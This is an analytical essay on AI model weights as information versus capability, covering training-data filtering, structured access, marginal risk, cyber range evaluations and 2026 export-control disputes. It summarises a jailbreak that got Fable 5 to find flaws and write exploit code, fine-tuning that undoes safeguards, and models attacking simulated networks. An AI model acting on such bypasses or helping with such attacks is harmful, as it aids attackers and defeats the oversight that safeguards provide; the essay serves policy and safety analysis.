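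Memorised text is also only part of the information a model can provide. Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation, and give the example of a model that correctly gives 2 to the power of 100, which may have seen the answer or learned to multiply. In their experiments with real text, once the training set was large enough, the models reproduced passages from it about as often as passages they had never seen. They could do this because the text was predictable, without recalling it. An analyst who searches the weights only for memorised information would miss whatever the model can work out.

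### Taking facts out of a model

If the problem is dangerous facts in the weights, a developer could leave those facts out of the training data and publish the resulting model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A milder filter, used on the smaller set for the final phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

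O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about topics such as virology and the history of bioweapons, which experts had written to stand in for dangerous knowledge. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game because always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

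The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models remained substantially resistant. Other researchers had undone earlier safeguards, which were added after training, in a few hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly broke the best of those earlier safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

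This is good evidence that weights hold facts and that the facts come from identifiable documents. It is weaker evidence about safety. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much, since it took them about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They think the real obstacle may be finding good training material. The documents and test questions they used had cost their makers more than $200,000. The models were also small and fairly weak, and were tested only on answering questions.

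The most important result for the information framing came from an open-book test. The researchers had an AI model write a question about each of 1,000 biology abstracts. A model trained on filtered data lacked the knowledge to answer the questions alone, but did well when it was also given the abstracts. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped the models from using the abstracts. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

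How worrying this is depends on where the attacker would get the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search engine can find it, the attacker could read it directly, and the model adds little. That is fair for their open-book test, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract in hand. It is less convincing for a paper too hard for an amateur to follow alone, because a model might explain it, and the test did not measure that.

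Moonshot's attempt to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking had a much smaller effect. According to Constantin, removing cyberattack material from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the published model kept 48 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3.

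One possible reason is that Moonshot started from Kimi K3, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training was presumably still there.

Another possible explanation is that hacking depends less on particular facts than a virology quiz, which mostly tests recall. According to Andreas Maier's article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the later training covered hundreds of kinds of task, and Moonshot was measuring the ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. A model that gets much better at reading and writing code will probably get better at writing exploits too, even if no one shows it an attack. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which explanation matters more, and the Kimi figures come from the company's launch announcement. But the cases suggest that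 a developer can remove a lot of hazardous information and still publish a capable tool for attackers.

### Who lacks the facts and could use them

The premises about attackers correspond to two factors in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for deciding whether to publish research. The first, counterfactual possession, is whether an attacker would get the knowledge even without the publication. They might discover it independently, get it from other attackers, or read it when somebody else publishes it. The second is the attacker's capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge. This depends on whether attackers would read and understand the research, how much else they would need, and whether they could use knowledge meant for defence to attack.

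Together these factors imply that publication most helps people with an intermediate level of expertise. Consider a method for growing a dangerous microbe. A person with no laboratory training could not carry it out, and a state weapons programme probably knows it already. Someone with a biology degree and some bench experience might be able to follow the method but not to invent it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". It extends to more expert people when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, since almost everyone else then learns something. It also extends to less expert people when the knowledge takes little skill to use, as with a ready-made program for breaking into computers.

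Even if a language model contains nothing new, it could widen the zone at the bottom by helping less skilled readers use published information. Unlike a research paper, a model can explain a difficult page again in simpler terms, suggest why an experiment failed, or translate a paper from a language the reader doesn't know. This help would count under Shevlane and Dafoe's second factor, absorption and application, but it would not show that the attacker had lacked access to any fact.

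Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners in this way in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the work. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks.

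By then, leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. The trial is therefore evidence against using such scores to measure what a beginner could do in the lab. If the models had the relevant facts, access to them was not enough. Steady hands, practice and the ability to notice that something looks wrong may have mattered more.

The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to detect a modest benefit to novices. Developers have since released much stronger models. The participants were also beginners, and on Shevlane and Dafoe's account the people who gain most already have some skill. Even at the time, the result was compatible with developers' caution. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the protections on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with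 basic scientific training, who know a little more than novices, to make weapons.

Whether attackers can get the facts elsewhere depends largely on which alternatives count. Bostrom wrote in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already public. If a model has memorised these genomes, publishing its weights reveals nothing about them that people could not find with a search engine. Much of the information in models comes from the open web, so the premise that attackers cannot get it elsewhere will often be false for isolated facts.

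Shevlane and Dafoe warn against stretching this reasoning. They say the whole population of wrongdoers matters, and that pointing to the most capable ones proves little about the rest. More controversially, they think researchers should ignore how likely it is that somebody else will publish the same thing, and how little a publication adds to existing literature. Instead, researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose ten laboratories can each build the same dangerous model. If each reasons that the other nine will publish anyway, all ten will publish, and each can say its own release made no difference.

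The argument for restraint conflicts with the practice of judging a release by its marginal risk. It is persuasive when other laboratories are still deciding, because restraint by one may encourage restraint by the rest. It is much weaker when the information has been in textbooks for decades, because no policy adopted now can remove it. A developer who ignores this will overestimate what secrecy can achieve.

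Defenders may also need the facts. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication helps defenders if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge, a solution exists, and they can get people to adopt it. A description of a software flaw usually meets these conditions, but the design of a uranium centrifuge does not, because knowing how to build one doesn't help anyone build better bunkers. Facts in a model's weights could be of either kind, so even an accurate list of the dangerous ones would not show that keeping them secret was safer.

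### What withholding keeps back

Withholding the weights does not necessarily withhold the facts, because the developer may still offer hosted access. An attacker can get a short fact with one successful jailbreak and then pass it on. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers does more to prevent uses that take many requests, because the developer has more chances to notice them.

Other models may contain the same facts. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models in their study had memorised the same passages of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*. The models came from American and Chinese developers, and the passages included famous quotations that many websites reproduce. If several open-weight models have learned a fact from the same public pages, another developer cannot keep it secret by withholding its own weights.

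The premise is more plausible when the facts are not public. A developer might train a model on a company's unpublished laboratory records, or use it to find software flaws nobody else has noticed and then train it on the results. Outsiders could not get those facts from a library or a rival's model. All four premises of the argument for withholding might then hold, at least until someone else makes the same discoveries.

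Even then, the developer may be able to release the model while withholding the facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could train it without dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only for trusted users. A developer releasing open weights could publish the filtered model and keep the database private. Users could still give the model the missing documents, but they would have to find them first.

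The researchers' choices followed this pattern. They published their models, including the one trained on unfiltered text, which they thought was less capable than other open models of similar size. Out of caution, they did not publish the collection of documents their filter picked out.

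## Weights as a dual-use capability

People can use a model through a chatbot without holding its weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a safety argument on this fact. Most advice on responsible publication at the time covered which files and papers a developer should share or keep secret. Shevlane proposed asking instead how people should get to use the technology.

### A file and a tool

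Shevlane begins by observing that a weights file is both information and a tool. People can inspect it, copy it and pass it on, and they can also run it on the right computer to finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. Philosophers of software had already made this point about computer programs, which are texts in a formal language and also work like machines.

A developer can therefore let people use a model without giving them its weights. Shevlane compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building without giving the cardholder the architect's plans.

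Shevlane thinks that choosing carefully what to publish works well for preventing the misuse of facts. For example, a hospital can tell an employer that a patient is fit for work and keep the diagnosis private. This approach works badly for "how to" information, such as a weapon's blueprint or a piece of software, because the same instructions have many applications. Anyone who knows enough to use the technology well also knows enough to misuse it, so Shevlane concludes that no "sweet spot" exists between sharing too little for any use and sharing enough for misuse.

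Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that it often produced offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text from it. Some users then got no text, while others found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot. Shevlane acknowledges that the persistent users may have been more responsible on average. Still, withholding the code only stopped less persistent users and did nothing to separate offensive replies from harmless ones.

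Shevlane's claim that there is no sweet spot is probably too strong for weights in general. O'Brien and colleagues later trained working models that lacked much of the biology knowledge most relevant to weapons. But when Moonshot tried something similar with hacking, most of the skill remained. The claim seems to hold best where the same skill is both useful and harmful. For example, a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help both the hospital's engineers and a thief.

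### Structured access and GPT-3

Shevlane's alternative is structured access, which lets people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. Structured access needs two kinds of control.

Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. They can be part of the software or of the procedure for getting access. Suppose a developer doesn't want anyone to diagnose patients with its language model. It could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its customers and turn away those who want to make diagnoses. Vetting leaves the model's medical knowledge available to other customers, such as a translator of patient leaflets.

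Modification and reproduction controls stop people from bypassing the use controls by changing the model or building another. The developer keeps the weights and training code private and secures its servers so that nobody can steal the weights or code. It may also limit how many requests each customer can make, so that nobody collects enough answers to train an imitation.

OpenAI released GPT-3 as a hosted service in 2020. Shevlane notes that it did so partly for commercial reasons and partly because it worried about mass-produced disinformation. The company sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam), and those it judged case by case (writing social media posts). It could enforce these rules because it saw users' requests, and it could change the rules later.

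OpenAI wanted the applications that other companies built on GPT-3 to be narrow. For instance, it would consider a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but not one that would talk about anything. A company could keep its chatbot narrow by placing a few sample questions and answers before each user's question, including one where the answer politely declines to discuss politics, because GPT-3 would tend to continue the pattern. This is a weak control on its own, but OpenAI could also monitor what the company sent to the model.

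By this standard, Shevlane does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access. OpenAI controlled only which files it published, and the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses.

Developers can also try to build controls into a copy of a model that people run on their own machines. Researchers have designed models that work properly only with a secret key, and others that perform badly if anyone changes their weights. A self-driving car needs a method like this because it cannot depend on an internet connection. Shevlane calls building in such controls an uphill struggle in general, since the user owns the computer.

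### What "dual-use" covers

Taken literally, "dual-use" covers anything with both beneficial and harmful uses, even a kitchen knife, so policies add a condition about how serious the harm would be. Shevlane points out that AI is dual-use on two levels. A system may itself have good and bad uses, and people may be able to turn a system with only good uses into one with bad uses.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether the model performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or whether someone could easily modify it to do so. Adding safeguards did not take a model out of the definition. This was the capability framing, since the definition depended on what the model could do and not on how its knowledge compared with what was already in print.

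US policy on dual-use research in biology is less specific about where the hazard lies. The 2012 version covered life sciences research that could provide "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that people could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or national security. A 2024 policy kept the four terms and was due to replace the earlier rules on May 6, 2025. The day before, Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy. His order focused on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes an infectious agent more harmful or more transmissible.

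Naming the four together makes sense for a board that reviews experiments, because it has to decide before anyone knows whether a project will produce a paper, a microbe or a machine. It helps less with a finished weights file. Whether the file is more like a paper or a machine matters, because a government can license a machine's owners but not everyone who has read a paper.

### Three hard cases

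If a developer publishes a model so large that nobody has the hardware to run it, the file is harmless for now, judged by what people can do with it. But publication is permanent and hardware improves, so an analyst would have to forecast when somebody could run the model and what else will exist by then. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer's graphics processor match the best AI performance within a year or less. These newer, smaller models could overtake the giant one before anyone managed to run it, in which case publishing it would have added little.

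Now imagine a lookup table that lists every possible prompt next to the answer that a certain model would give. Nobody could build one. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a table of all prompts 20 tokens long would need

50,257²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴ rows,

and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine in 1981 to argue that something could behave intelligently without being intelligent. For a hazard analysis the interesting point is that the table is plainly information, as a list of questions and answers, and yet it would be as useful to an attacker as the model. If the model's ability to write attack code justifies withholding it, the same reasoning applies to the table.

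The lookup table stores each answer separately, so its owner could delete the rows about weapons and publish the rest, and no later training would bring those rows back. A model uses overlapping sets of weights for many different answers, so its developer cannot simply cut out the harmful ones. The table would therefore have something close to the sweet spot that Shevlane says how-to information lacks, except where a single answer serves both attackers and defenders.

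The last case is a model that designs biological molecules. Suppose it proposes a harmful design that was not in its training data and that no scientist has thought of. An analyst who searched the training data or the published literature would not find it. The weights contain the design only in the sense that the right prompt can make the model produce it, which is a capability. Examining the model's outputs is therefore a more direct way to find the hazard.

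What a model enables depends on the other tools its user can access. A design the model produces harms nobody until someone makes it, and whether it would work is often uncertain. DNA synthesis companies can screen their orders, and Shevlane mentions calls to build locks into the machines that print DNA. If those controls worked perfectly, the same model would be much less dangerous.

### The capability case for withholding

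Someone who wants to keep a model's weights private because of what the model can do has to defend five claims:

1. When people run the model, it does a substantial part of the work of causing serious harm.
2. People who want to cause that harm can afford to run it.
3. They have nothing equivalent already.
4. Publication would not help defenders more than it helps attackers.
5. Hosted access would keep most of the model's benefits.

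Together, these five conditions support withholding the weights for as long as they all hold. A model that contained no secrets, only information from public textbooks, could meet all five if it worked quickly and cheaply enough.

### What models can do

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. They trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

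These versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with o3 indicates gpt-oss's absolute ability, but it is weaker evidence about what publication would change, because anyone who wanted to misuse o3 had to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring. The relevant comparison for an attacker's options is with other open models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open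 models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. Since gpt-oss was not weak on this test, the case for publishing it relied more on the fact that others had already published similar models.

The strongest evidence on hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has models attack simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

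That network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test with stronger security and no planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing and building the test with help from the security firm SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools.

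*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several reasons why a real company might be harder to attack than the simulated network. The network had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI defenders to notice an intruder and respond. Its software lacked recent patches. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services most organisations use. A set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

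AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what OpenAI's customers could do. This makes the test more relevant to a decision about publishing weights, because a developer can't count on its safeguards surviving in other people's copies. If OpenAI were considering publishing GPT-6.2 Astra's weights, it would have trouble denying that the model can do much of the work of an attack.

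A lower score would be harder to interpret. What a model can do depends partly on the software around it, which stores its notes, gives it tools and controls when it asks a person for help. AISI thinks better software, larger budgets or a human partner could all improve on its results, and people can add these to a published model for years afterwards. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer who relies on a low score to justify publication is therefore also assuming that other people's later additions won't make the model dangerous.

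### What an attack costs

In the GPT-2 debate, cost mainly meant the cost of training a replica. Once the weights are public, an attacker pays only to run the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin reports that the quickest run cost about $50.

Open models can be cheaper still. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same amount of text would cost about $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through The Last Ones than the other models, so these costs are not for equal performance. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost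 $0.28.

Some harmful work still costs more. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, a price that would deter a casual attacker but not a criminal gang.

Money is only one of the six attributes Zhang proposes for describing attackers. The others are technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure and the time they are willing to spend. A biologist with a laboratory and a teenager working alone might have the same $200 for computing, but the biologist could do far more with a model's advice. The gap may be narrower in hacking, because the model can carry out many of the steps itself.

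### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

A model may be able to do serious harm at a price attackers can afford and still have a low marginal risk, if they can already download another one that is just as good. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for estimating marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps:

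1. Specify the threat, including who would do what to whom.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the extra risk from releasing the weights.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Criminals were sending phishing emails, which pretend to come from a bank or an employer, long before language models existed, and email filters and warnings to staff already stop many of these attacks. An analyst would therefore need evidence that phishing emails written by an open model get through more filters, fool more people or cost less to send than the ones criminals already use, not just evidence that the model can write a convincing one.

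Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to estimate the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Earlier papers often disagreed because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. NTIA took a similar approach in its 2024 report for the US government. It recommended that officials not restrict open weights yet, but collect evidence so that they could act if the risks grew. Both judgements concerned models far weaker than today's.

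AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 matched the hacking skills of closed models from 6 to 10 months earlier. When it tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, the gap had narrowed to 4 months on short tasks and just under 7 months on simulated networks. AISI places more trust in the short-task result because it had 70 short tasks and only a few networks. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3.

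The lag is roughly the time a frontier developer gains for everyone else by withholding its weights. If OpenAI had published GPT-6.2 Astra's weights when the model launched in mid-November 2026, attackers would have had its abilities at once. If the gap of 4 to 7 months persists, they will get something similar from an open model between March and June 2027. AISI warns against assuming that the gap will persist, because open developers may be unable to match the recent jumps in closed models' abilities.

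How much it helps to delay a model's release by a few months depends on what defenders do in that time. For example, if 500 of 1,000 hospitals with outdated systems replaced them within six months, a capable open model released after that would threaten 500 hospitals, while the same model released today would threaten all 1,000. If none of the hospitals did anything, the delay would only postpone the attacks.

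A developer already behind the frontier would give attackers nothing new by publishing a model no better than GLM-5.3, even if the model could do a great deal of damage. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* agreed in June 2026 with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that nobody could any longer reserve powerful hacking abilities for people with good intentions. That conclusion was premature for the best models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

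Bengio and colleagues object in the *International AI Safety Report* that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each new open model makes a certain kind of attack 5% more common than before, and every developer accepts any increase below 10% and so publishes its model. After 20 releases, the attacks will be about 2.65 times as common (1.05²⁰), although no developer has broken its own rule.

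Measuring from a fixed date would show the total increase in risk, but it would also attribute to the twentieth developer the risk added by the other nineteen. If only the twentieth developer withheld its model, attackers would use the nineteenth. Marginal risk is therefore a fair guide to what one company's decision will change, but a poor basis for deciding how much risk a society should allow. A limit on total risk would have to bind every developer and be in place before they released their models. Even marginal risk is hard to calculate because, as Zhang points out, it needs a baseline that different analysts can agree on.

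### Attacks with cheap open models

By late 2026 there was evidence of harm outside the laboratory. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers took programs that security professionals had developed to test their clients' defences and combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

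The NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker lacked. But the attackers had become faster, more persistent and cheaper to support. An analyst who treats the model as a tool would see the changes in speed and cost as the hazard, even though the account contains almost no dangerous new information.

Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports an example from Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks dozens of groups leaving more and more decisions to AI. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Loui also said that the right surrounding software could turn older open models,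 such as DeepSeek's, into powerful hacking tools.

This is good evidence that attackers can afford open models and find them useful, but it doesn't show how many attacks there would be without them. NCSC named open models and resold hosted access together, so some attackers might have bought stolen access if they had no open model to download. The agency also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. That makes the threat manageable for a well-run bank, but less so for an organisation that has neglected its computers for a decade, which is the kind that cheap, continuous searching is likely to find.

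### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders use AI too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. If defenders found and fixed every flaw before attackers could use it, publishing a model that is good at hacking might make everyone safer.

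Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and Epoch AI's Firefox test suggests that a published fix can show attackers where to look. Defenders also have to watch every way in, because an attacker needs only one. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker whose agent crashes a stranger's server can move on to the next target, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment with its patient records. David Chismon, one of NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

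These are judgements about AI in general, and whether to publish weights is a narrower question. Large software companies can use the best closed models to search their own code, so they may not need the weights to be published. Attackers who get banned from hosted services have more to gain from publication. But a small firm with confidential code may be unwilling to send it to another company's servers, and for that firm an open model could be the only practical defence. For hacking, the evidence on balance favours withholding a model that is well ahead of the open ones, but this conclusion does not apply to every other kind of misuse.

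### What hosted access preserves

Hosted access preserves most of the benefits of open weights for someone who wants help with an essay, but fewer for people who need to control the model. AISI points out that an organisation can run an open model without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a special task, and rely on it to stay the same, since no provider can change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires the weights. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as an example, because its release let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

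Shevlane thought hosted services could recover part of this. A provider could fine-tune its model at a customer's request after checking the proposed change. It could also run outside researchers' programs for examining the model's inner workings and return the results. A shared hosting organisation could do the same for university laboratories that can't afford the infrastructure. This would suit researchers who know in advance what to measure, but it would frustrate those who want to explore. None of these arrangements protects a customer whose provider goes bankrupt or raises its prices.

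Shevlane acknowledges that structured access also gives AI companies power over everyone else, but he doubts that publishing weights would spread that power as people expect. Anyone who downloads a model can use it freely but gains no say in how others use it. Similarly, handcuffs are cheap and widely available, but this has not given ordinary people the police's power to arrest. He would prefer governments or independent bodies to set the rules for access. Otherwise the company decides, and it may have a commercial reason to call its rivals' open models dangerous.

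### Controlling the tool or its use

People who favour open weights often argue that the law should govern what people do with general-purpose tools, not the tools themselves. Criminals use computers, cars and spreadsheets, but governments punish fraud without asking software companies to withhold spreadsheets. They add that almost every use of a language model is legal, that the developer cannot foresee the illegal uses, and that restricting weights affects hospitals and students as well as thieves.

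The argument for punishing misuse rather than restricting the tool is strong when the police can catch offenders and the damage is limited. It is weaker for a tool that lets one person attack thousands of organisations from another country, because punishment comes late, if at all. Societies restrict some tools with many good uses when the worst outcomes are severe enough. DNA synthesis is restricted, for example, though customers can still get harmless sequences.

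Regulating use also requires someone who can see it. A company that hosts a model can allow nearly all requests and refuse the few that look like preparations for an attack, but nobody can do this for copies that people run themselves. Keeping the weights on a server can therefore be a way to regulate use, provided that people trust whoever runs the server. This restriction is hardest to justify for models whose worst realistic misuse is something the courts already handle.

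## Weights in export control and free speech law

A government that wants to stop a company from publishing a model or offering it abroad has to fit the model into legal categories that lawmakers wrote for other things. In the US, the two most important bodies of law are export control law, which restricts what people may send or reveal to foreigners, and the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to suppress speech. In both, lawyers have had to argue about whether weights inform people or run machines.

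### An export category for weights

US export rules for dual-use items cover goods, software and "technology". For a machine tool that can shape missile parts, the machine is a good, the program that steers it is software, and the drawings and know-how needed to build another are technology. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that technology means any "information necessary" to develop or use an item the rules cover.

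The rules also cover some disclosures made within the United States. If a company in California shows controlled drawings to a French engineer on a work visa, the law counts that as an export to France, which lawyers call a deemed export.

Weights do not fit this scheme well. A computer runs them as it runs software, but no programmer wrote them. They are information, but they are not much like drawings for building a machine, because the weights and the architecture together already make up the machine.

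In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security classified the weights of some advanced closed models as technology. It added them to its control list as entry 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Software entries have a D and equipment entries an A. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the entry covered the values a model had learned in training if the developer had used 10²⁶ or more operations to train it. That many operations would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second.

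The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model can do, but a poor guide to which facts it contains. The bureau had therefore classified weights as information but used their likely capability to decide which ones to control.

Companies needed a licence to send such weights to any country. According to the National Law Review, officials were to presume approval for a list of allied countries and refusal for all others. The bureau did not control published weights, because the export rules exclude software and technology that are already public. It also exempted some models that a company had made by further training an open one. According to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the threshold also rose with the most advanced published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could have exported without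 a licence any closed model trained with fewer.

Exempting public material from 4E091 makes sense if weights are treated as knowledge, since a licence requirement cannot remove a formula from a textbook. The rising threshold was also a crude test of marginal risk, because it let companies export models no more advanced than those foreigners could already download. The exemption is odder if weights are treated as a tool, because a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad but apparently not to post them for everyone, which is riskier. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Publication is an obvious chokepoint, but 4E091 let developers decide whether to publish.

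The entry hardly took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had given companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, just before the deadline.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic hosted both versions and did not publish their weights.

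Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence for any export or transfer of either model. The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened the company with criminal charges. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

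Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which the department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. According to Just Security, the department had fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to control exports to China. Applying one to a model and to access to it was new.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that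 every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration.

This dispute was about capability and marginal risk, and neither side's case depended on secrets stored in the weights. Anthropic also came close to framing the model as a product when its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow jailbreak.

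Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

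### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous answers the model could give, and all use of the model.

A control on the weights would fit the export rules best. But people who use a hosted model never receive its weights, so the control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein worries that those employees could include some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

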